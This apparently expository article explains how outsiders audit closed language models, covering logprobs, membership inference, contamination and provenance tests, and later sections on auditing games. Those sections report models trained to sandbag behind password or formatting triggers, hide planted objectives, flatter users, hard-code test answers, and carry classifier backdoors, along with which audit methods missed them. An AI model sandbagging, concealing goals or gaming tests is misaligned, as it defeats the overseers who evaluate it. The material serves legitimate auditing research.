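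Token scores could help an auditor investigate why a model's behaviour changed. A new hidden prompt changes h but not the output matrix W, so the scores stay within the same d-dimensional space. If later scores fall outside that space, the provider has changed W or replaced the model. If they stay inside, the provider may have changed the prompt or retrained other parts of the network. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on saved training stages of a small public model and found that an output from one stage fitted only that stage's space.

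The width doesn't explain a refusal. Meta's LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B, from the research group EleutherAI, both have a width of 4,096 despite their different training. If the teacher's chatbot were also 4,096 wide, its refusals could still come from training, a hidden prompt or a filter. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers are not linear.

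### Which services return logprobs in late 2026

Outsiders can now get logprobs from some OpenAI and Google models, but mostly not from the most capable ones:

| Models | Logprobs? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning is always on | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off; up to 20 tokens at each position | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes; up to 20 tokens at each position | User report and Google's reference |
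| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | User report and a forum reply |
| Gemini 4 models | Unclear | Google's reference |

Google's documentation for Gemini doesn't match what users report. *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes an option to return logprobs for 1 to 20 tokens and lists no exceptions. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports getting none from either model, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A reply says that the whole 3.X series no longer returns logprobs and that this is intentional, but the thread doesn't identify its writer as a Google employee. Users in an earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describe losing access overnight.

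Even a model that supports logprobs may not return the full list of alternative tokens. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that several GPT-5 models returned the logprob of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 later returned all 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. An auditor should therefore test the exact model before designing a study around its logprobs. Michaelov and colleagues describe access to output probabilities as far from universal.

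### How the numbers can mislead

A list of the 20 most likely first tokens leaves out thousands of others but limits how likely they can be. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.04% and "Sorry" is not listed, then "Sorry" has a probability of at most 0.04%. If the listed probabilities add up to 98.5%, all the unlisted tokens share the remaining 1.5%. A rise in the refusal rate from 0.1% to 1% could go unnoticed within that 1.5% if the refusals began with many different tokens.

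The same request can also return different probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues saw this on OpenAI's API and suggested that several copies of the model, running on different hardware, might give slightly different results. When two tokens are nearly tied, even a tiny change in the logprobs can switch which one the model picks and change the whole reply. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B, a model with public weights, gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

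Repeating the requests in alternation, as when comparing endpoints, shows how much logprobs ordinarily vary. If the logprob of "Sorry" varies by about 0.1 between identical requests, a rise in its probability from 0.001 to 0.01 stands out, because it adds 2.3 to the logprob. A rise from 0.001 to 0.0011 adds just under 0.1 and could easily be noise.

Hidden reasoning causes a more serious problem. If r is the reasoning that a model writes before its reply y, the overall probability of the reply to prompt x is

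P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) P(y | x, r).

A logprob taken after the reasoning gives only P(y | x, r), the probability of output y given prompt x and the one reasoning text r that the model happened to write. Suppose that, while reasoning, the model decides to refuse in one run in 1,000 for "program" and one in 100 for "worm", and then almost always carries out its decision. "Sorry" will have a probability near one after a decision to refuse and near zero after any other decision. Neither probability reveals the overall refusal rate, so the teacher again needs about 1,050 requests per wording.

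Turning reasoning off avoids this problem but may change the behaviour. In Zhang's role-playing experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used forbidden knowledge far more on its lowest reasoning setting than on its high setting. Logprobs collected with reasoning off may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with reasoning on.

Fine-tuning affects what a probability says about the world. A model is well calibrated if answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this. If a question has two possible answers and the first is correct in 70% of similar cases, the average loss is

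−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to the first answer. The loss is lowest when p is 0.7. In reinforcement learning with one point for each correct answer, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1. Training can therefore push the model towards near-certainty about an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. Developers often limit how far this training can move the model, which reduces the effect.

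Dong suggests accepting a label only when its probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%. This threshold first needs to be checked on examples with known answers, to see how often the labels above it are right. Poor calibration matters less in the worm experiment, where the teacher wants to know how likely the model is to write "Sorry", whether or not a refusal is justified. It matters a great deal for conclusions about training data, because a fine-tuned model that gives "she" a probability of 0.95 after "The nurse said that" wasn't necessarily trained on texts in which 95% of the nurses were women.

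## Inferring training data and training history from outputs

Suppose someone tells the teacher that the chatbot refuses questions about worms because its developer trained it on a security company's web page, which advises people never to discuss malware. This explanation makes three separate claims. If D is the training data, d is the page and T(D) is the model that training on D produces, they are:

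| Claim | What has to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The page was in the training data | D contains d | The developer's records, or a test result that would be very unlikely if D did not contain d |
| The model learned from the page | T(D) differs in some way from T(D without d) | A trace of the page in the outputs that nothing else in D explains |
| The page caused the refusals | T(D) refuses more worm questions than T(D without d) | Retraining without the page |

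Each claim can be true while the next is false. The developer may have used the page once among billions of others, with no detectable effect on the model. Or the model may be able to recite the page but refuse only because later training rewarded refusal.

### The missing comparison

A membership inference attack is an attempt to infer from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version calculates the average logprob of the text's tokens, because training on a text makes it more probable. But a text full of common phrases also gets a high score, even if the model wasn't trained on it. Some attacks therefore adjust for how much a file-compression program shrinks the text, or use only its least likely tokens.

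Researchers often measure an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The result depends heavily on which unseen texts they choose. With a closed model, researchers can usually be certain that a text is unseen only if it was written after training ended, and such texts differ from older ones in other ways.

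*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who compares training books published before 2020 with unseen books published after 2023. Even if the model ignores its training data and always gives the same output, the auditor can separate the two groups by their vocabulary and topics. A careless auditor would count this as evidence that the model reveals its training data. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the reported success of earlier attacks on language models to such differences, and reports that most attacks did no better than guessing on properly matched texts.

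Zhang, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that poor experiments are not the only problem. Proof requires a known false-positive rate, which is how often the attack would flag the text if the model had not seen it. Measuring that rate directly would require training similar models without the text. Testing the attack on newer texts, which the model cannot have seen, is a poor substitute. Suppose an attack wrongly flags only 1% of new essays, and then flags an old essay that consists mostly of Bible verses. The model would predict the verses well even if it had never seen the essay, so the false-positive rate for this essay could be much higher than 1%.

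### Random strings as a fair comparison

The repair that Zhang, Das and colleagues propose is to create a fair comparison before publication. Suppose the security company draws one of 1,000 equally likely random strings and puts it on its page. After a new model comes out, the company ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model gives them. If the model never saw the chosen string, the draw can't have affected the ranking, so the string is equally likely to land anywhere:

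P(rank ≤ k) = k/1,000.

It would therefore come first by chance one time in 1,000. This holds for any model and any page, because the company made the draw itself.

The 0.001 figure is the probability that a model that never saw the string would rank it first, not the probability that the developer never used the page. If a model that had seen the page would rank the string first 30% of the time, a first-place ranking multiplies the odds that the model was trained on the page by 0.3/0.001, or 300, but the final odds still depend on the odds before the test. A company that tests 50 independent models that never saw the string has about a 5% chance that at least one will rank it first by luck. The model may also have learned the string from a copy of the page on another site.

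Planted strings can't help with a model that has already been trained, and a developer's web crawler may discard them if they look meaningless. Rossi and colleagues avoid both problems by using "natural identifiers", random strings that already occur in ordinary web data, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (fixed-length codes calculated from a file). Because the formats are public, an auditor can generate as many alternatives as needed.

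For each identifier in a suspect dataset, Rossi and colleagues generated 127 others of the same type. They scored all 128 with several membership attacks, combined the scores, and noted where the real identifier ranked. If the model was not trained on the dataset, the real identifiers should be spread evenly over the 128 ranks. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

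They tested this on three Pythia models and one OLMo model, whose training data are public, using 100 identifiers per dataset. In all 31 tests on training data, the p-value was 0.0031 or less. In the seven tests on data the models had not seen, it was at least 0.066, so a threshold of 0.01 gave no false positives. The signal from a single identifier was weak. On the largest Pythia model, the simplest attack had an average AUC of about 0.60 for training data, compared with 0.51 for unseen data.

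Seven tests are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, so the main support for the method is the argument from random draws. That argument fails if the generated strings differ systematically from the real ones. Rossi and colleagues found that mistakes such as generating hashes with the wrong letter case produced false positives. They also adapted the method to maths problems by replacing the numbers. They generated the "real" problems in that trial the same way as the alternatives. The comparison might be unfair for an existing textbook, because people who write problems prefer numbers that divide neatly.

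Rossi and colleagues tested only models with public weights, where they could check the answers. Their attacks need the probability of a chosen string, which most closed services no longer return.

### Membership as an observational study

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) defines membership in terms of the causal effect of including a text in training. Retraining a model many times, randomly choosing each time whether to include the text, is a randomised trial. Training one model on a random selection of many texts is also a randomised trial, but with interference, because the texts can affect each other's results. Comparing old training texts with newer unseen ones after the fact is an observational study. The texts' age and style are confounders because they differ between the two groups and can themselves affect the model's outputs.

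Cebere and colleagues correct for confounding with a propensity score, π(x), which is the probability that text x is a training text judging by the text alone. They estimate it with a classifier that never sees the audited model. By Bayes' rule,

log odds of membership = log[π(x)/(1 − π(x))] + log[p(θ | x, member)/p(θ | x, non-member)],

where θ is the model. Only the last term reflects what the model reveals. Suppose the wording of a text gives it an 80% chance of being a training text, or odds of 4 to 1, and the model's output raises this to 90%, or 9 to 1. The model has multiplied the odds by only 2.25.

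In one version of the audit, Cebere and colleagues randomly discard correct guesses that the text alone makes easy. They always keep a guess when π is 0.5, but only one time in four when it is 0.8 and one time in 99 when it is 0.99. They tested this correction on a small GPT-2 model, using passages from its training data and computer-generated ones. They express leakage as μ, the distance in standard deviations between two bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as models trained with and without a given text. Late in training, the correction reduced the lower limit on μ from 1.86 to between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the classifier.

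The correction can't make two very different collections of text comparable. Cebere and colleagues also applied it to an earlier comparison between Enron emails, which were in Pythia's training data, and emails from a separate spam collection. Classifiers could tell the two collections apart from the text alone, with an AUC of about 0.98. After correction, the lower limit on leakage fell to zero.

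This method requires texts already known to be in or out of the training data, so it measures how much a model reveals about that data in general. It can't show whether the security company's page was included. The propensity score may also miss a relevant difference between the groups. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier so that sceptics can try to find one that separates the groups better.

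### Contamination tests on commercial models

Developers often report their models' scores on published tests. A high score may partly reflect memory if the questions were in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) developed a test for contamination that doesn't need logprobs.

They give the model the beginning of a document and record whether it predicts the next token correctly. They then repeat the request with extracts from similar documents in the same dataset placed in front. If the dataset is new to the model, the extracts tend to help. If the model has memorised the documents, the extracts can get in the way. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse:

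S = hurt/(helped + hurt).

In one patent from a small Pythia model's training data, the extracts helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, so S is 0.85. In a patent outside the training data, they helped at 10 and hurt at 1, so S is 0.09.

Only about 10% of positions change. To save requests, Lau and colleagues test up to 16 positions per document, choosing positions whose preceding words also appear in the extracts. With two requests per position, an audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests.

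On 11 models with known training data, the score separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. The unseen datasets were mostly newer or different in kind, and a classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.72. So Lau and colleagues also ran a direct experiment, training copies of a small model on a set of maths problems, a set of programming problems, both or neither. A text classifier could separate the two sets perfectly.

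| Trained on | Score for maths problems | Score for programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Maths only | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Programming only | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The scores varied with training rather than with the type of text. This is strong evidence that the test can detect training in that model, although four passes over a small dataset leave a much clearer trace than ordinary pretraining would.

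The test worked poorly on commercial models. It needs assistant prefill, which lets the customer write the start of a reply for the model to continue. In the open models, an ordinary chat format cut the share of correct first predictions from about 74% to under 2%. Even with prefill, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually responded like an assistant instead of continuing the document, and reproduced the next token at only about 1% of positions. Opus's perfect score of 1.00 on one set of maths problems came from only three changed predictions in a single document.

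Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the documents properly, but their scores didn't clearly separate seen from unseen text. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 on Wikipedia articles from an old public training dataset and 0.48 on Reddit posts from 2026, which it can't have seen. Lau and colleagues suggest that capable models already predict familiar text so well that the extracts change few predictions. A low score on a popular test is therefore weak evidence that the developer kept it out of training. Lau and colleagues conclude that black-box evidence alone can't prove that a developer used specific data.

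### Testing whether one model descends from another

Outputs can sometimes reveal more about a model's ancestry than about any single text in its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model descends from another, for example through fine-tuning. The name refers to a palimpsest, a reused parchment that still bears traces of earlier writing. The test relies on the fact that language models memorise later training texts slightly better than earlier ones, a pattern that can survive fine-tuning.

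The tester takes passages from the suspected parent's training run and compares two rankings: the order in which the parent saw them and the probability the suspect model gives them. If the parent's developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model has no reason to favour the later passages. The rank correlation ρ over n passages then gives the statistic

t = ρ √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)).

With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a t-statistic of about 1, which could easily be chance. A million passages give about 10, which would occur by chance roughly once in 10²³ tests. Subtracting the logprobs of an unrelated model makes the test more sensitive, because it removes variation that comes from some passages being easier for any model to predict.

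Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. The three clearest failures among the Pythia versions were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of one Pythia model, which says the model was trained on a version of the data without duplicates. The model's outputs instead matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

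Similar answers are a less reliable sign of ancestry. Using another group's similarity measure, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a Pythia model was more similar to another Pythia model trained independently on almost the same data (0.80) than to one of its own fine-tuned descendants (0.77). Parikh's fingerprints could also fail to distinguish models trained independently on such similar data.

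The test can work without logprobs. With one sampled token for each of 3 million passages, it gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated in May 2025 that an audit of GPT-4.1 mini would cost about $180. However, they tested models that anyone can download, and a chat format could disrupt the measurement on a commercial service, as it did in the contamination test. The tester also needs to know the order of the parent model's training data. Researchers can reconstruct this order for OLMo, so an outsider could check whether a closed model descends from it. If the suspected parent were another closed model, the outsider would need its developer's help.

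| Method | Access to the model under test | Reference information |
|---|---|---|
| Basic membership inference | Probability of the disputed text | Unseen texts that match it in every relevant way |
| Planted random string | Probabilities of all candidate strings | The true string and the method of drawing it |
| Natural identifiers | Probabilities of chosen strings | Suspect data with many identifiers, and the rule that generates them |
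| Correction for confounding | A membership score for each text | Known training texts and known unseen texts that overlap in style and content |
| Black-box contamination test | Next tokens after a supplied text, usually through prefill | The suspect dataset and recent texts for comparison |
| Palimpsestic test | Probabilities or many sampled tokens | The parent's shuffled training order |

Evidence that one model descends from another doesn't establish what caused a particular behaviour. If the teacher's chatbot descended from OLMo, it might have inherited its refusals or acquired them in later fine-tuning.

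### Reasoning from the training objective

Researchers can also predict a model's behaviour from what it was trained to do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. One such task is decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, since the same rule works for every message. GPT-4 decoded likely sentences much more accurately than unlikely ones.

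McCoy and colleagues derived the prediction from the training objective before seeing the errors, so its success supports their explanation. The support is limited because at least two other explanations predict the same pattern. A model trained on the same texts with a different objective, such as filling in missing words, might also favour common sentences. And any sensible decoder that sometimes misreads letters should prefer a plausible message, as people do when they read bad handwriting.

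A researcher could separate these explanations by training models on the same data with different objectives. Without that experiment, it is plausible (level 4) but not established that next-word prediction contributes to GPT-4's errors.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is harder still. Suppose a chatbot never answers "I don't know". This fits the reward described earlier, one point for each correct answer, because a guess may score a point and admitting ignorance never does. But doubling the reward would encourage the same behaviour, and so would penalising admissions of ignorance. The chatbot might also have learned the habit from web pages, where people who don't know an answer seldom post one. OpenAI once traced a verbal habit to a reward, but it had its own training records, which outside researchers lack.

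### Where do political refusals come from?

Chinese chatbots often refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The cause might be pretraining data from a censored internet, fine-tuning that taught the model to refuse, or a separate filter in the service. China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values". These rules give developers a reason to censor, but they could do so in any of these ways.

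The filter is the easiest explanation to test when a company publishes its model's weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can run the model without DeepSeek's service. *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) found that R1 still refused politically sensitive questions when run locally. Those refusals therefore don't require a filter or hidden instruction on DeepSeek's servers, although the company's website may also have a filter.

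It is harder to tell whether a behaviour comes from pretraining data or from fine-tuning. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared Chinese and foreign models on questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often in both Chinese and English. Because much English writing on these subjects is uncensored, the English refusals favour fine-tuning as the cause. Censored pretraining data could still be responsible, since behaviour learned in one language can carry over to another, and a developer might remove sensitive English texts too.

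The firm refusal is another clue, because a model that had only read a little about the killings would be more likely to give a vague or mistaken answer. The model probably learned to refuse during fine-tuning, although its pretraining data may also have included refusals by other chatbots.

The American company Perplexity later trained R1 to answer such questions and released the result as R1 1776. This shows that further training can remove the refusals, but it doesn't show where they came from, because further training could remove them even if they began in pretraining. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek's published base model, which has not had R1's later training, would be more informative. If the base model accurately continues an article about the killings and R1 refuses to discuss them, a later stage of training is probably responsible. The comparison would not identify which examples or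 rewards in that stage mattered, and outsiders can't make it when a developer withholds both models.

### The missing retraining experiment

Retraining without the security company's page would measure its effect on the refusal rate r:

effect = E[ r(T(D)) ] − E[ r(T(D without d)) ],

where E is an average over repeated training runs with different starting weights and data orders. Repetition is necessary because chance differences between runs can change what a model learns, as they did with the Clock and Pizza networks.

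An outsider can't run this experiment on a closed model because it requires the original data, code, rewards and settings. Most auditors couldn't afford it even if they had these. According to Cebere and colleagues, training a modern model takes thousands of days of work by GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation.

Even the developer could get a misleading answer by removing only one page. If a hundred other pages give the same advice, the refusals might continue without it, just as the earlier chatbot still refused when the experimenter deleted only "worm" or only "infect". The developer would have to remove all the pages that give this advice, and perhaps the refusal examples from fine-tuning too.

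Outsiders can run a similar experiment on a small open model, as Lau and colleagues did with the maths and programming problems. If adding pages that warn against discussing malware to the small model's training data makes it refuse worm questions, such pages can cause refusals, but the closed model may still refuse for another reason. Some providers also let customers fine-tune closed models, so an outsider can add the suspected type of training data and see whether refusals increase. But outsiders can't remove data that the developer has already used, so they can't find out whether the original refusals depended on it.

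## Tests on models whose hidden cause is known

An outsider who explains a closed model's behaviour seldom finds out whether the explanation was right, because the developer keeps the records needed to check it. In a planted-cause test, researchers can check explanations because they train a known behaviour or objective into a model themselves. They give the model to auditors who don't know what was planted, then score the auditors' answers. Suppose researchers built ten chatbots that refuse questions about computer worms, each because of a different change in its training. If an auditor identified the change in four of them, the auditor's methods would have a measured success rate of 40%. Planted causes are the only controlled way to measure this rate. Because the researchers own the model, they can also give some auditors its weights and others only its replies, and measure how much the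 extra access helps.

### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective based on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward to score highly, and trained it not to reveal that objective. Teams with different kinds of access then tried to find the objective, and three of the four succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). Lamerton and Roger report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features people can interpret, could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

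Unlike that game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues at UK AISI, 2025) included harmless models designed to mislead the investigators. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging, or scoring below their true ability on tests. The two sandbagging models were Cedar and Oak. Cedar imitated a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on cybersecurity puzzles, and only when the prompt listed its tools with the usual four-space indentation. Of the three harmless models, one overused double negatives, one switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

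The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and testing the models' activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get two or three right on average. It correctly identified Oak as sandbagging, but gave each harmless model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging and judged only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit to deploy. The activation tests gave better evidence than the transcripts, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

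The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer restored much of Cedar's performance and revealed that it had been holding back, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The same training sometimes raised a harmless model's scores, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

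*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with models that made no attempt to hide. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Concealment probably explains part of the difference in success, but the planted behaviours also differed, and five models per trial are too few to measure the effect of concealment.

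### An AI agent as auditor

Human teams are hard to assemble and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, which can repeat one any number of times. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others are narrow, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

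The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and the other on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen PRISM-4 behave this way. Because the models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, the researchers also trained them to conceal it, using two methods. The first used only conversations with the disclosures edited out. The second, called KTO, also used the original disclosures as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two concealment methods produced 56 models.

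The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and set its system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The auditor tested every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, which the agent operates itself | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
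| Prefilling, with a second model writing many prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing many prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Five white-box tools, on average | White-box | about 35.6% |
| Steering towards honesty, the worst of the five | White-box | 22.3% |

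Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply, user sampling means getting the model to write the user's next message, and text completion means removing the chat format and letting the model continue raw text. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, another model's descriptions of the activations, and steering, which changes the activations to push the model towards a certain kind of answer.

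The white-box average across the four groups of models combines gains on some groups with losses on others. On models with the milder concealment training, white-box tools raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points if the models had learned from documents and by 0.9 if they had learned from conversations. On KTO models, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points respectively. In models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours, perhaps because a model trained on documents about itself readily writes more of them. On KTO models that had learned from conversations, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

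These figures overstate what an outsider with an ordinary API account could achieve. The three best tools count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but a chat service normally adds the chat format itself, which rules out text completion and user sampling. Some services allow prefilling. For many closed models, the relevant figure is therefore the 35.5% for chat alone, which was obtained with a fairly small auditing model.

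A tool could also uncover good evidence that the agent failed to use. One planted behaviour was to write the expected test answers into a program and present it as a complete solution. Sparse autoencoders revealed features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When the agent did follow up on the same kind of evidence as the autoencoders had revealed, its success rate could rise sharply. It found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 with prefilling and a second model.

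### Secrets and how to get at them

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box methods often did best. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying having it. The first gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish. The third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, told what kind of secret to look for, acted as auditor.

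When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Guessing the gender would succeed half the time. White-box tools helped less in both cases. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of the secret. No method worked well for the secret word until the researchers combined the methods with other techniques, such as asking for the word in another language.

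Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, reduced concealment by training a second model to imitate the first. They used AuditBench models that had learned from documents, and trained the imitators on those models' replies to ordinary chat questions. Under the most direct prompt, the imitators confessed in 65% of replies at their peak, compared with 22% for the originals. An auditor given three such replies and no list of candidates named at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for imitators and 38% for originals. The imitators seem to have learned about the behaviour faster than they learned to hide it. But the method used the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and most of the gain disappeared when the imitator came from a different base model, which is a problem for outsiders because they rarely have a copy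 of a closed model's base.

White-box access is more clearly useful for confirming a cause. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a trial with planted objectives in two models, including promoting an invented brand of dessert. The researchers found internal features associated with each objective, and suppressing them reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of replies to none. This kind of intervention can establish an internal cause (level 5), and no black-box tool can make it. However, the researchers chose the features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that didn't, which required knowing the objective in advance, so the trial didn't test whether the method could find an unknown one.

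### False alarms

All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour to find, and the agent gets ten guesses per model, so a 58% success rate doesn't mean that 58% of its guesses are right. If each successful audit contained just one right guess, fewer than 6% of all guesses would be right, and in a real audit nobody would know which ones they were.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured wrong reports directly. They used models that predict whether a stroke patient will die or need care, which are much simpler than a chatbot. They planted one flaw, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor, in each of 24 models and included eight models with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times using only queries. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models and listed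 it first in 68.

GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the problems that failed were real but small, but a later analysis found no sign of 15% of all the checked problems in the models. A program written to look for these flaws found all 24 and reported no problem that failed the test. Its programmers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, but GPT-6 Astra's prompt also listed them.

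Language models can report goals that nobody planted in them. When Prasanna and colleagues pressed an unmodified Llama model to name its goal, 9% of its replies matched one behaviour that AuditBench plants in its test models, a desire to make users emotionally attached, and 6.5% matched another, self-promotion.

False alarms matter more when real hidden objectives are rare. Suppose that one in five closed models has a hidden objective, and that an auditor finds 58% of them but also reports an objective in 20% of the models without one. Among 100 models, the auditor would make about 12 correct reports and 16 false ones, so only about 42% of the reports would be correct. The same auditor would never raise a false alarm in a trial where every model has an objective.

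### Flagging inputs that carry a backdoor

Auditors can also look for single suspicious inputs. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that classify texts and explain each decision. An attacker had trained the models to give a chosen label whenever a text contained a hidden trigger. These were ordinary backdoors, unlike the cryptographic ones that no efficient test can find.

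The main test asks the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, and calculates

D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂).

G₁ is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also occur in the text, and G₂ measures how closely the summary matches the most similar clause. If a trigger makes the model call a hostile film review positive, and the summary contains the words "praise" and "enjoyment", which appear nowhere in the review, D will be close to 1. The auditor uses 256 clean texts to set the threshold so that about 5% of them are rejected.

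Liu and Zou tried 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In 37 of them, at most 2% of the texts with triggers both got the attacker's label and passed the test. In the worst combination, half did. The test never rejected more than 3.7% of clean texts.

An attacker who knows about the test can also train the model to write convincing summaries. Liu and Zou therefore add a second test, in which the model quotes its evidence and then classifies the quotes alone, separate parts of the text, and the text without the quotes. A text looks more suspicious if the quotes or the parts get a different label, or if the label stays the same once the quotes are removed. On one news dataset, with a threshold that rejected 10% of clean texts, 69% to 92% of these disguised attacks passed the first test. Adding the second test reduced this to between 46% and 63%.

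Neither test identifies the trigger or shows what caused the decision. A quote can contain the trigger sentence and still look like ordinary evidence, and the compromised model is also the one checking the quotes. To show that particular words caused the label, the auditor would still have to remove them from a flagged text and see whether the label changes.

### Behaviour, objective or training cause

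The trials asked auditors for different things, so their success rates aren't directly comparable:

| Trial | What auditors or tests had to identify | Kind of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | A hidden objective | Objective | 3 of 4 teams |
| Taylor and colleagues | Which models held back, and on which tests | Behaviour | 1 of 5 models; 2 of 5 with training access |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Which models were saboteurs | Behaviour | All 3, with no false alarms on 2 others |
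| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 hidden behaviours | Behaviour, sometimes with its goal | 35.5% with chat; 58.0% with the best tool |
| Cywiński and colleagues | A secret that shaped the replies | Information the model used | Over 90% for two of three secrets |
| Prasanna and colleagues | The topic of a hidden behaviour | Behaviour | 38% for originals; 78% for imitators |
| Liu and Yang | A flaw in the predictions | Behaviour | 69 of 72 audits |
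| Liu and Zou | Texts that carried a trigger | Behaviour on one input | At most 2% of attacks passed in 37 of 40 combinations |

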